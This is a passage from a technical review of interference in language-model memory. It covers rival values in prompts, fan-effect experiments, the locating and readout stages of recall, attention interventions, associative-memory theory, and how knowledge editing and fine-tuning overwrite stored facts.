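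Adding 10,000 tokens of filler between the clauses weakened the lexical mechanism in Gemma-2-2B and almost eliminated the positional signal for the first half of the list, except for the first clause. Distance can therefore make the binding itself less precise, at least in a small model.

### One subject with several values

All the people and things in these prompts were distinct, so the experiments do not show how a model handles two facts about Paul. The lexical mechanism would find two clauses containing his name and would need the relation to choose between them. The positional mechanism would have two positions for Paul. A pointer would be unambiguous, but an earlier step would have to choose the right one. With labels, a model might give "guitar" and "physicist" the same label because both belong to Paul, or give each sentence its own label, which would leave Paul with two. Feng and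 Steinhardt used one country per person, so their results fit either possibility.

Rival values are harder to separate, because they have the same relation as well. Only their order or some other detail tells them apart. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, compared two tasks that show the difference. In one, the prompt sets KEY1 to "apple" and later KEY2 to "banana", then asks for KEY1. In the other, it sets a single key to "alpha", then "beta", then "gamma", and asks for the first value. They separated the assignments with filler that contained many decoys. These are the percentages of correct answers:

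| Model | Filler tokens | Two keys, one value each | One key, several values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 256 | 99.5 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 256 | 10.7 | 4.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,048 | 38.5 | 0.1 |

All three models did worse when one key had several values. This may be partly because that task requires interpreting the word "first" and keeping track of order, which the task with two keys does not require.

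### Locating the fact or reading it out

A model can answer wrongly because attention goes to the wrong fact or because later steps misuse the right one. In *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026) separated matching from content by exchanging parts of the attention computation between pairs of prompts with the same length and a similar structure but different answers. Exchanging only the value vectors, which carry the content, made models answer as if they had been given the other prompt. A model can therefore match correctly and still answer wrongly if the content is wrong.

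Karim and colleagues used a linear probe to look for the right value in Qwen2.5-3B's final layer on trials where the model had named a wrong one. With 256 tokens of filler, the probe recovered the right value on 74% of these errors when there were two keys and 35% when one key had several values, compared with about 2% by chance. With 512 tokens, these rates fell to 39% and 12%. The right value had evidently reached the final layer on many errors, which suggests that the model failed to read it out. But the probe recovered it much less often when the competing values shared a key, so the problem may have started earlier on those trials.

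They also copied the outputs of individual layers from successful runs into failed ones. Across three families of models, late attention layers tended to restore the right answer, while late feed-forward layers tended to corrupt it. In a test with two keys and 1,024 tokens of filler, restating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. This does not show which stage had failed, because the extra copies both make the value easier to find and give the readout more evidence for it.

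Larger models may fail at either stage. Ghaffari and colleagues asked models to cite the record they based each answer on. Among records in the same format, Claude Sonnet 4 cited the wrong record as often as it gave a wrong answer. GPT-4.1 cited the right record every time, even when its answer was wrong, though it made only about three errors. A citation is part of the model's output, so it may not match where the model's attention went.

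*Why Can't They Remember?* (2026), a study of memory for sound across several turns of a conversation, measured attention directly. Models did not give the relevant turn less attention as conversations got longer, and their attention was no more spread out when they failed than when they succeeded. However, the study averaged attention over whole layers, which could hide a change in the few heads that retrieve the answer.

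### Gong's test of the two explanations

Gong carried out the most thorough comparison of the two stages, on 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each model did the N-back test from psychology, which involves comparing each letter with the one $N$ places earlier. A *lure* is a letter that matches one at the wrong distance, such as three places earlier in the 2-back version. The models answered "match" to 79% of lures one place from the right distance, compared with 4% of other non-matches (medians across models).

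Gong measured performance with $d'$, the distance between a model's responses to matches and to non-matches, in units of their spread. A score of 0 means chance performance. The median score fell from 2.57 on the 1-back task to 0.91 on the 4-back task.

Gong identified the heads that mattered by running each model on pairs of sequences with opposite answers and copying one head's output at a time from one run to the other. Gong then checked what the five most important heads attended to on each error. When a model missed a true match, their attention rarely favoured a neighbour of the target. In 41 to 57% of misses, attention was on the target but the heads' output already pointed to the wrong answer. In another 27 to 43%, the output pointed to the right answer but later layers lost it.

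Lures gave almost the opposite result. On 91 to 96% of the trials where a model wrongly accepted a lure, a neighbouring item, usually the lure, got more attention than the target. Gong still attributes these errors to readout. The heads attend to earlier copies of the current letter, and on these trials the lure is such a copy, so attending to it is reasonable. The model then has to detect that the letter is at the wrong distance. A linear probe could do this almost perfectly from the model's vectors, and on the 2-back task it identified 95% of the lures the models had accepted.

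Gong then changed the models to see what would help. One change sharpened the attention of the three most important heads by dividing their scores by 0.67. Another removed half of the information about letter identity from every earlier item except the target, at every layer. The median changes in $d'$, over 43 combinations of model and $N$, were:

| Change to the model | Median change in $d'$ |
|---|---|
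| Sharpen attention in the top three heads | +0.05 |
| Remove half the letter information from non-targets | +0.60 |
| Remove a random part of the same size from non-targets | −0.03 |
| Remove the letter information from the target | −1.54 |

Removing information from the distractors helped in 42 of the 43 cases. In the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, it raised $d'$ on the 3-back task from 1.60 to 3.38, higher than the unmodified model's 2.42 on the easier 2-back task. This is not a practical remedy, because the experimenter has to know which item is the target.

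Gong explains the difference with a simple model of the decision. If the experimenter removes a fraction $\alpha$ of the distractors' content,

$$d'(\alpha) = \frac{\mu + (1-\alpha)\beta}{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_z^2}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the signal from the target, and $\beta$ is the bias that distractors introduce, which is negative when lures push the model towards "match". Distractors also add variance $\sigma_D^2$, and other noise adds $\sigma_z^2$. Removing distractor content reduces both the bias and the variance, whichever head the content came through. Sharpening a head reduces only the distractor content that passes through that head, which is already small if the head attends mostly to the target.

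### What the experiments do not separate

The small gain from sharpening is only limited evidence against a locating problem, because sharpening increases the lead of whichever item has the highest score. In the worked example, dividing the scores by 0.67 would raise the guitar's share from 0.67 to 0.91 when nine compatible facts score 7. But sharpening could not break a tie with a rival value, and it would increase the rival's lead if the rival scored higher, as the lure usually did when a model accepted it.

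Removing letter information from distractors may affect attention as well as readout. A transformer computes keys and values from the same running vectors, so a distractor whose letter is less distinct should also match the query less well. Some of the 0.60 gain could therefore come from attention moving away from the distractors. Measuring attention before and after the removal would show how much.

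Gong also trained small transformers from scratch. A model with one attention layer got worse as $N$ increased, but a two-layer model's $d'$ stayed between 6.4 and 7.2 from 1-back to 6-back. The second layer lets the model copy the earlier letter to the current position and then compare the two directly. Softmax attention therefore does not necessarily cause interference on this task, though the pretrained models had not learned to avoid it.

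### Why attention share can still predict errors

Gong concludes that models usually find the right item, while Liu finds that recall gets worse as the target's share of attention falls. These findings seem to conflict, partly because the two studies measured different things. Gong counted an item as located if it got at least as much attention as either neighbour. A target with 30% of the attention and neighbours with 25% each would pass this test, but in Liu's study 30% was below the level at which Qwen2.5-1.5B began to fail. A model can therefore give the right item the most attention and still pass on a lot of competing content.

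The tasks also differ. Liu asked for a number, which the model can copy from the statement it attends to, so the attention share largely determines how much of the right number is available to it. In the N-back test, the model must compare two letters and determine how far apart they are. It still has work to do after finding the earlier letter, so more steps can go wrong.

Most of the loss in Liu's experiment came from rival values, which match the question as well as the target does. On Gong's missed matches, the letter that the heads were matching was at the target, so attention would be expected to go there. Gong's lures are closer to rival values because they share the cue, and on lure errors attention favoured the competitor. The two studies agree on this point more than their conclusions suggest.

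Liu's results also allow for a role for readout, since later steps evidently magnify the effect of lost attention. If the probability of the right number were proportional to attention share, a graph of loss against the logarithm of one over the share would have a slope of 1. Liu measured slopes between 1.40 and 3.97. For Qwen2.5-1.5B the slope was 2.22, so halving the share cut the probability to about a fifth on average. After accounting for attention share, the number of rival values explained at most another 4% of the variance in loss. This is what one would expect if rivals impair recall by taking attention, though it is only a correlation.

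Compatible facts could disrupt recall less than lures or rival values do, because a compatible fact can be the wrong kind of answer. If the question is what Paul has, and the answer is a guitar, the readout can still reject "physicist" even when attention goes to his occupation. Accepting a lure, however, leads to "match", which is one of the two possible answers, and a rival value is a number, just like the correct answer.

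## Compatible facts and rival values for the same subject

If a model can rule out "physicist" because the question is about what Paul has, then other kinds of facts about Paul should interfere little with recall of his possessions. A second possession that replaces the guitar should interfere much more. Researchers have tested rival values many times but have hardly tested compatible facts. Even experiments on the fan effect, which vary the number of facts about a subject, usually use the same relation for those facts.

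### The fan effect in language models

In 2024, *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect* reported what appears to be the first fan experiment on language models. Each prompt listed 26 sentences such as "The nurse is in the studio", with the same fans as in Anderson's original experiment. The prompt then named a person and a place, and the model had to complete the statement with "present" or "absent". The experimenters recorded the probability that two open models, Mistral and SOLAR, assigned to each answer.

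For pairs that were in the list, the fan had no significant effect on either model's confidence. For pairs that were not in the list, both models became less confident in "absent" as the person's fan grew. A larger fan for the place also lowered Mistral's confidence but raised SOLAR's.

These results measure the model's confidence, not its accuracy, because the analysis left out low-probability answers to study cases that the model had judged correctly. They therefore do not show that a larger fan makes a model forget. Some of the absent pairs also named a person who appeared nowhere in the list. A model can reject those pairs because the name is new, so part of the trend may come from the difference between a person with no facts in the list and a person with one.

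Cao and colleagues found the same contrast in GPT-4.1 with fans of up to 20. For each pair, they calculated

$$a = \ln \frac{P(\text{in the list})}{P(\text{not in the list})}$$

from the model's output probabilities. For pairs that were in the list, the average rose from about 6.6 at a fan of 1 to 8.3 at a fan of 20, so the model became more certain of them. For new combinations of the same objects and places, it rose from about −4.7 to 0, which means even odds. The extra facts did not weaken the model's memory of the true pairs, but they made it much more willing to accept false ones.

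The size of this effect is uncertain. GPT-4.1 answered all 1,960 questions of a run in one growing prompt, and its rate of false acceptance rose from 12.7% in the first 280 questions to 64.9% in the last 280. An object with a fan of 20 came up in about 40 questions during the run, half of which put it in the wrong place, so earlier questions may have caused some of the confusion. The description of the design also seems incomplete, because with 20 objects and 20 places at each level, a fan of 20 puts every object in every place, leaving no false pairs to ask about. But the effect began at a fan of 3, so it does not depend on the highest level alone.

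Like the facts in Anderson's experiment, these give one subject several values for the same relation, so they do not show whether a fact about Paul's job makes a fact about his guitar harder to recall.

### Other facts about the same subject

A test of compatible facts has to keep the subject and change the relation. The fixed-length experiment by Ghaffari and colleagues did not do this. A typical question asked for the castle of Stannis Baratheon, a character in *A Song of Ice and Fire*. In the condition named "same domain, different attribute", the other 299 records covered the lineages, battles and geography of the same fictional world, and all the models tested answered every question correctly. The condition with shared surnames gave the castles of Robert, Renly and other Baratheons, but no condition added other facts about Stannis himself.

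Weaknesses in the experiment could also have hidden or exaggerated interference. The records agreed with well-known novels, so a model could have answered some questions from training. Claude Sonnet 4's drop to 88.9%, the only significant one, came from four wrong answers out of 36. More than a third of calls to Claude failed, and those may have included harder questions.

A smaller test in the same paper comes closer to varying only the relation. It used the secret-code prompts in which Ghaffari and colleagues had measured attention, but changed the sentences around the code. When those sentences gave numbers with a different label, such as "backup code", Gemma-3-4B always answered correctly. The label was enough to distinguish the target from other numbers of the same kind, as expected if attention or the readout can use the relation.

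When the other sentences had the same wording as the target and differed only in the number, accuracy fell to between 0 and 7%. But then nothing in the prompt showed which code was correct, so with $k$ decoys even a perfect memory would be right only one time in $k+1$. Ghaffari and colleagues also varied the number of decoys among 50 distracting sentences, with 15 trials for each number. Their results are close to what guessing would give:

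| Decoys | Correct answers | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 7% | 17% |
| 10 | 13% | 9% |
| 20 | 7% | 5% |
| 35 | 7% | 3% |
| 50 | 0% | 2% |

The steep fall is therefore no evidence that the model had trouble remembering.

*Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators* tested 27 recent models on passages that each gave five compatible facts about one invented subject. For a fruit, these included its botanical name, the colour of its flesh and the altitude at which it grows. With the full passage in view, the models were more accurate than the 201 people who took the test, and a paragraph about a second fruit with the same attributes hardly affected them, though it lowered the people's accuracy by 5.2 percentage points.

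The study did not vary the number of facts about the fruit, so it cannot measure how much each one reduces accuracy, though the models' high accuracy means any reduction must be small. It was also a lenient test of confusion between subjects, because the wrong options never contained a value from the passage. A model that mixed up the two fruits could not choose the other fruit's colour.

Janik found that the same people's occupations harm recall more than other people's do. This still appears to be the only direct evidence that a shared subject matters by itself, and it comes from one old model. The newer results suggest that compatible facts do little harm to recall in current models when the relation is clear. A better test would keep the length of a list fixed and vary how many of its facts concern the person in the question.

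### Many values for one category

Wang and Sun tested rival values on a much larger scale. Their prompts contained a stream of entries such as "visual art: Braque" and, later, "visual art: Pollock". The stream covered 46 categories, each with between 3 and 400 values. The entries were in random order, except that no category came up twice in a row. At the end, the model had to give the latest value in every category. Unlike the test with identically worded codes, this one had instructions that settled which value was correct.

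Accuracy fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of values, and it fell more slowly in larger models, which all started with perfect scores. At 400 values, all but one of the medium-sized models had dropped to zero, while the largest still gave many correct answers.

Distance can't explain this decline. If the order is random, a category's latest value is on average about 34 entries from the end of the stream when each category has 3 values, and about 45 when each has 400. But the whole stream grows from 138 entries to 18,400 over the same range, so prompt length could still be a cause.

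The straight-line decline does not always hold either. When Wang and Sun presented the updates in a fixed order instead of shuffling them, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a threshold that depended on the model, then dropped abruptly to near zero. Accuracy therefore depends on the order of the values as well as their number.

In another experiment, Wang and Sun gave each category 20 values and lengthened them by joining words together. With ten words per value, every model scored below 40%. They conclude that longer values use up the same limited capacity as more updates do. But a longer value is also harder to copy without a mistake. A model that got each word right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would reproduce only 35% of ten-word values correctly.

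### Testing the number of rivals at a fixed length

To rule out prompt length as the cause, Wang and Sun kept the stream the same size, with 125 or 350 values in each of 46 categories, and varied how many categories the model had to report. Accuracy again fell linearly with the logarithm of that number. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to report two categories but scored below 5% when it had to report all 46.

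This shows that length is not the only cause of errors, but it does not show that rival values are the cause. Every category had the same number of rivals throughout, while the number of values the model had to find and write out increased. The result suggests that many rivals are not enough to cause failure, because Llama 4 Maverick reported two categories almost perfectly despite more than a hundred old values in each.

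Guo and colleagues provide the missing control by varying only the number of rival values in prompts of equal length. Of Qwen2.5-7B's 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable. GPT-4o and models with about 70 billion parameters handled more updates, but still made errors with 64 old values. They answered every question correctly when prompts of the same length (320 lines) contained no old values.

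The shared cue matters, not just the presence of other values. Guo and colleagues compared 120 prompts on which Qwen had failed with versions that it answered correctly. The versions differed only in the name of the variable in the earlier assignments, with all values and their positions unchanged. This resembles Janik's comparison between the same people and other people, but with rival values. Because the comparison included only prompts that renaming fixed, it does not show how often renaming helps.

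Guo and colleagues also used the two versions to look for the cause. They copied the key vectors of the old values from a successful run into a failed one. This closed 49% of the gap between the two runs in how strongly the model favoured the current value over the old one. Copying the key vectors of the current value instead made the result worse. Much of the problem therefore came from how well the old values matched the question.

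Recency still had some influence. In another test, a dialogue mentioned an old preference again and made clear that it no longer applied. Moving this mention closer to the question raised the rate at which Qwen returned old values from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o returned no old values in either version.

### First value or latest value

Chattaraj and Raj used a similar stream of updates in 46 categories, but asked for the first value as well as the latest. Each model saw the same kind of stream for both questions, so any difference between the scores must come from what the question asked. They report complete results for 39 models. On average, these models recalled the latest value 94% of the time when each category had 3 values and 3% of the time when it had 300. Recall of the first value fell much later:

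| Values per category | Average recall of the first value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 93.9% |
| 50 | 96.0% |
| 100 | 72.9% |
| 200 | 45.5% |
| 300 | 24.6% |

Across all the levels, every model recalled the first value better than the latest, the opposite of the usual finding in people. This is also strong evidence against decay as the main cause. At the highest level, the models recalled the first values more often than the latest, even though the first values were almost 13,800 entries from the question and the latest were usually only a few dozen away.

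Chattaraj and Raj think that attention favours early text. The placement of the values may be another reason. The first values of all the categories came together in a block at the start, while the latest ones were scattered among other updates near the end. A model can therefore find a first value by looking in one place, but to find the latest it has to make sure that no newer value follows.

Their breakdown of the errors covers these 39 models and 15 others with incomplete results:

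| Type of error | Asked for the first value | Asked for the latest value |
|---|---|---|
| No value given | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Another value from the same category | 46.0% | 56.1% |
| A value from another category | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| A value not in the stream | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| A nearly correct value | 1.8% | 0.7% |

Most errors about the latest value were old values, as interference predicts. But more than two in five were missing answers, which are harder to interpret because a model that has to report dozens of categories may leave some out of a long reply even if it can recall their values.

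The averages also hide large swings in accuracy between sessions. With 200 or more values per category, a model could get over 85% of the latest values right in one session and under 5% in the next. If each value became gradually harder to find, most sessions should fall in between. Chattaraj and Raj attribute the swings to attention, which they think settles on either early or late text. The swings might also occur because a model applies the wrong rule to its whole answer, for example by reporting the first values instead of the latest.

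### Problems in the reported scores

Some of Chattaraj and Raj's figures seem inconsistent. They score each model by the area under its accuracy curve, plotted against the logarithm of the number of values, and the maximum is about 188. GPT-5 and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 share the top score for first values, 186.4, but at the highest of the six levels tested, o1 was right 100% of the time and GPT-5 38%. If the levels are joined by straight lines, a model that ends at 38% can score at most 182.

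Llama-3.2-3B showed the opposite pattern, recalling none of the first values when there were 3 per category and 76% when there were 300. More rivals should not improve recall this much, so the zero may reflect a problem with the format of its answers.

The scores for the latest value raise similar doubts. Both o1 and o4-mini scored 22.0, exactly what a model gets if it is always right with 3 values per category and always wrong with 10 or more. It would be surprising if two strong reasoning models failed completely at 10 values, particularly when o1 recalled the first values almost perfectly at every level. Lost or misread answers seem at least as likely an explanation.

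GPT-3.5-turbo, also among the 39 models, has an input limit of about 16,000 tokens. The highest level has 13,800 entries of several tokens each, so the whole stream can't have fit. Such problems make individual scores and rankings unreliable, but they do not overturn the general pattern, which appears in all 39 models.

### Disagreements between the studies

Wang and Sun found that larger models resist interference better. Among 30 open models, size and input limit together explained 26% of the variation in scores, and only size was statistically significant. Chattaraj and Raj found that size explained 49% of the variation in recall of first values but only 6% in recall of the latest values, the kind of recall Wang and Sun tested.

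The second result depends on parameter counts that are partly guesses. Chattaraj and Raj list GPT-4.1 and its much smaller sibling GPT-4.1-nano at the same 1,760 billion parameters. They also tested more mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and so have less capacity than their total size suggests. Wang and Sun give better evidence that size helps, because they used only open models for their comparison and sorted them into four broad size classes. Guo and colleagues' finding that larger models cope with more updates supports the same conclusion.

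The studies also differ on how often models invent answers. Wang and Sun report that models under heavy interference increasingly gave values that had never appeared in the stream. Such values made up less than 1% of errors in Chattaraj and Raj's data, and Guo and colleagues found none among Qwen's 333 errors. Wang and Sun's inclusion of very small models may explain some of the difference. It could also matter that Guo and colleagues asked for one value at a time, while Wang and Sun asked for 46.

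Studies also disagree about which old value a model returns. Guo and colleagues found that models mostly returned recent ones. In all seven of GPT-4o's errors with 64 old values, it returned one of the last two. Chattaraj and Raj found that errors came disproportionately from early values when there were few updates, and from the middle on average when there were many. Wang and Sun's results contain both patterns. With few updates, the wrong answers were usually values just before the latest one, and with more updates they spread back towards the beginning.

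The form of the question can also change which errors appear. On a test of changing preferences, Qwen2.5-7B was about equally accurate when it wrote its own answers and when it chose from a list, but old preferences made up 82.1% of its errors when writing and 29.4% when choosing. Two studies that use different formats can therefore find different kinds of errors even if their models have the same difficulty with old values.

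### How recent models score

Recent models can handle a single variable with many old values. In Guo and colleagues' tests with 256 old values, GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 questions correctly, while GPT-4o returned an old value on 32 of them even though it could reason briefly first. GPT-5 did much worse in Chattaraj and Raj's test, scoring 99.2 out of about 188 for the latest values, possibly because it had to follow 46 categories instead of one variable.

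Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score for latest values in Chattaraj and Raj's study, at 170.3. It scored only slightly higher for first values, at 178.4. If these figures are right, a transformer can recall the latest value almost as well as the first.

The benefit of reasoning before answering is less clear. Wang and Sun compared four reasoning models with versions that answered directly and found an improvement in only one pair. All the models date from May 2025 or earlier, and the reasoning versions often ran out of space once there were about a hundred updates per category. Guo and colleagues found that brief reasoning helped Qwen2.5-7B in shorter prompts. They also tested four reasoning models on planning and purchasing decisions whose requirements changed partway through. The models chose the best action in 88 to 95 of 96 cases, and the rest were technical failures or unusable answers.

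The newest models in the study still failed when the current value depended on a long chain of changes. On logs of 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Claude Opus 4.8 ran out of space on another nine and gave a wrong answer on the remaining 13. Because the questions require much reasoning as well as recall, the logs are a poor measure of interference alone.

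### Attempts to reduce interference

Telling a model to ignore old values does not help much. Shortly before the end of the stream, Wang and Sun inserted an instruction to forget all previous updates to a category. At 100 updates per category, the instruction improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points. The wrong answers tended to be values from just before the instruction, as if it had drawn the models' attention to the text around it. Asking the models to focus on what came next was no more effective.

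Wang and Sun got better results by making the task appear to end partway through the stream of updates. They inserted a question about the current values, an invented answer from the assistant, and a message that introduced the remaining updates as a new task. With this change, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45. The models' accuracy still declined as the number of updates grew. The method also encourages a model to disregard everything before the break, so it doesn't help when a later question concerns an older value.

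Guo and colleagues changed attention directly. A program identified the current value and the old ones, then added a number $\beta$ to the attention scores of the current value in selected heads and subtracted it from the scores of the old values. This multiplies the ratio of attention between current and old values by $e^{2\beta}$. They compared it with a simple reminder that stated the current value just before the question. These are the percentages of correct answers when the program adjusted $\beta$ for each prompt:

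| Model | No change | Changed attention | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.5 | 95.2 | 99.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.7 | 93.1 | 68.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7 | 88.6 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4 | 81.4 | 98.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.1 | 91.9 | 82.8 |

Changing random heads or random positions helped less, and reversing the change lowered accuracy. This is good evidence that the balance of attention between rival values affects which one the model returns. The change is less useful as a remedy, because the program that makes it needs the right answer in advance. The program found that answer by matching the fixed phrases that the test dialogues used for updates, and ordinary conversations are not so regular.

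Xie (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, proposed a system called SleepGate that learns to recognise outdated entries in the key-value cache. One component marks an entry as outdated if a later entry seems to concern the same thing. Another gives each entry a retention score $r$ between 0 and 1, and the system adds

$$b = 5 \ln r$$

to the entry's attention score. An entry with a retention score of 0.01 gets a change of about −23, which removes practically all of its attention. The full design can also delete or merge entries, but the version that Xie tested only reduced their attention.

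Xie trained a tiny transformer of 793,000 parameters, with and without SleepGate, to report the latest value for an item:

| Values for the item | With SleepGate | Ordinary full cache |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.5% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 97.0% | 2.0% |
| 15 | 73.5% | 3.0% |
| 30 | 16.5% | 2.5% |

The comparison with the ordinary cache is weak evidence about interference, because that model had evidently not learned the task. It was right only 8% of the time even when the item had no competing values. SleepGate also had extra parameters and was trained with labels identifying the outdated entries.

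SleepGate's performance also declined, and with 30 values it returned an old one in 62% of cases. Xie suggests that many outdated entries might together take too much attention even after each has been suppressed. That can't be the reason if the suppression works as intended, since 29 entries reduced by a factor of $e^{23}$ would still have almost no weight. Xie also suggests that the system could no longer distinguish between so many similar entries, which is more plausible. To suppress the old values without losing the current one, SleepGate has to make the same distinction that the model itself had difficulty making.

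## Facts learned in training

A model stores the facts it learns in training in one shared set of weights, and learning a new fact changes those weights. A new fact about a subject can therefore damage the stored form of an older one as well as compete with it at retrieval, whereas later text in a prompt can only compete with earlier text. This damage resembles the unlearning that Melton and Irwin proposed as a cause of forgetting in people.

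### A linear associative memory

The simplest model of shared storage is a linear associative memory, a single matrix that holds many pairs of vectors. Each fact has a key $k_i$, which represents its subject and relation, and a value vector $v_i$, which represents the answer. (These are different from the keys and value vectors of attention.) The matrix is a sum of outer products, which Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *Attention Is Not Retention*, write as

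$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$$

Multiplying the matrix by the key of fact $j$ retrieves

$$W k_j = v_j\,(k_j \cdot k_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} v_i\,(k_i \cdot k_j)$$

The first term is the correct answer, at full strength if the key has length 1. The second term is the error, which contains every other fact's value vector, weighted by how much that fact's key overlaps with the query. The error is zero only if all the other keys are at right angles to the query.

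Facts about one subject overlap if their keys share a component for that subject. As an invented example, suppose each key is 0.8 times a subject vector plus 0.6 times a relation vector, and that all these vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The keys for "Paul has a guitar" and "Paul lives in Dublin" then overlap by $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. A query about what Paul has returns

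$$W k_{\text{guitar}} = v_{\text{guitar}} + 0.64\,v_{\text{Dublin}}$$

If the value vectors are also at right angles, the guitar scores 1 and Dublin scores 0.64, so the answer is still right. But adding "Paul works in Dublin" raises Dublin's score to 1.28, and the memory returns Dublin instead of the guitar, even though the new fact doesn't contradict the one about the guitar. Adding "Ann has a piano" does less harm because it shares only the relation with the guitar fact, so the piano scores 0.36.

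A linear memory has no softmax to turn a moderate lead in score into a large lead in weight. But as long as the two keys about Paul differ, some matrix other than the plain sum returns both answers exactly, and training that reduces the error will move towards it. If the keys are identical, no matrix can do this, because one input can't produce two outputs.

### How much the weights can hold

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2025) proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that the capacity of an associative memory is nearly proportional to its number of parameters. A matrix with $d$ rows and $d$ columns can store $N$ facts if $d^2$ is larger than $N$ times some power of $\log N$. The proof assumes that the keys and value vectors are random and that every key has a different answer.

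Random vectors help because they hardly overlap, typically by only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ when they have length 1. Most stored facts add the product of two such overlaps, about $1/d$, to the score of a given wrong answer. These contributions are as often negative as positive, so $N$ of them add up to only about $\sqrt{N}/d$, which is small as long as $N$ is well below $d^2$. This result does not apply to keys like those in the example about Paul, because their overlap of 0.64 comes from a shared subject and does not shrink as $d$ grows.

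Nichani and colleagues also proved that a one-layer transformer can store several facts about each subject. In one of their constructions, Paul's name adds a point to every answer connected with Paul, and "lives in" adds a point to every place where someone lives. If Paul lives in Dublin and plays the guitar, Dublin gets two points and the guitar gets one. This works because they assume that no two relations share an answer. If Paul also worked in London, where other people live, London would get two points too.

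Nichani and colleagues kept each subject's vector random and put the facts in the matrices that process it. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained the subjects' vectors as well. They found that each vector came to contain a mixture of the answers about its subject, and that the feed-forward network picked out the answer for the relation in the question. To test this, they froze the network and gave the subjects new vectors that encoded a new set of random facts. The network answered many questions about these facts without further training, so it had learned to select answers rather than memorise particular ones.

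For $N$ subjects with $R$ facts each, they proved that vectors with $6R\log N + 1$ entries are enough. Doubling the number of facts about each subject roughly doubles the vector size needed, while doubling the number of subjects adds only a little. Each subject has its own vector, so the total storage is about the same as in the other account, but here the competition is mainly among facts about the same subject.

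The models' errors show this competition between facts about the same subject. With 16 facts about each of 4,096 subjects and vectors that were too small (24 to 48 entries), 78 to 84% of errors gave another fact about the right subject, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. However, the test made this confusion easy because all 16 relations drew their answers from the same pool. An answer to the wrong relation was therefore always the right kind of word, whereas "physicist" would be the wrong kind after "Paul has a".

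Large models retrieve facts in a more complicated way than either account describes. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the layers that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B need to retrieve facts such as Angela Merkel's mother tongue. Most facts required several layers, often not adjacent, and for most facts a second set of layers could also retrieve them. A single matrix can illustrate how facts interfere, but it can't predict how much they will in a real model.

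### Editing several facts about one subject

Knowledge editing changes particular facts in a model without retraining it. Three popular methods, ROME, MEMIT and PMET, treat feed-forward matrices as linear associative memories. They compute a key for the subject and a value vector that makes the model give the new answer, then change the matrix so that the key retrieves that vector.

In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) compared edits to several facts about one subject with the same number of edits to different subjects. They tested six editing methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B. ROME, MEMIT and PMET did much worse when the edits shared a subject. The other three methods were less effective overall, but a shared subject made little difference to them. When the first and last edits in a sequence were about the same subject, the first was much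 less likely to survive, so later edits disturbed earlier ones.

Duan and colleagues attribute the problem to the keys, which these methods compute at the last token of the subject's name. Two facts about the same subject therefore get almost identical keys, and the matrix has to return different value vectors for nearly the same input.

Duan and colleagues show the losses only in graphs, but Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, give numbers for a similar test. They edited 100 facts at once, either all about a man called John Smith or each about a different person, with the same relations and answers in both cases. These are the percentages of successful edits with MEMIT and with a form of ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the new facts:

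| Model | MEMIT, different subjects | MEMIT, one subject | Fine-tuning, different subjects | Fine-tuning, one subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 30 | 23 | 26 |
| GPT-J | 100 | 27 | 47 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99 | 31 | 23 | 28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99 | 38 | 73 | 67 |

MEMIT's success rate dropped sharply with just two facts about John Smith. Fine-tuning was less successful overall, but a shared subject hardly affected it. The large losses therefore come from the way MEMIT assigns keys, so they don't show that ordinary training has similar trouble storing several facts about one person.

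Word order also affects how many edits succeed. In "John Smith's doctoral advisor is", the model computes the vector at "Smith" before it reaches the relation, so the key can't depend on the relation. In "The name of the doctoral advisor of John Smith is", the relation comes first, so the keys differ between relations and more edits succeed.

Dong and colleagues' own method searches for a single value vector that gives the right answer to every edited question about the subject. It raised the success rate for John Smith to 51–71%. One vector can evidently encode several facts if later layers select among them by relation, much as Ravfogel and colleagues propose.

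### Overwriting in ordinary training

Fine-tuning can still damage old facts about other subjects. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on up to a million invented facts that placed a location in a country. Some locations had names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million name-like locations, its accuracy on facts it already knew before fine-tuning fell by 39 percentage points from its peak, but with identifiers it never fell by more than 4 points.

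This is equivalent to comparing similar facts with neutral filler in a prompt. The amount of training was the same, so the number of steps since the model learned the old facts can't explain the difference. Kaplan and colleagues also made two sets of names that were partly identifiers. With 10,000 facts of each kind, the loss rose from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the average similarity between the model's internal representations of the new names and of real cities rose from 0.45 to 0.71.

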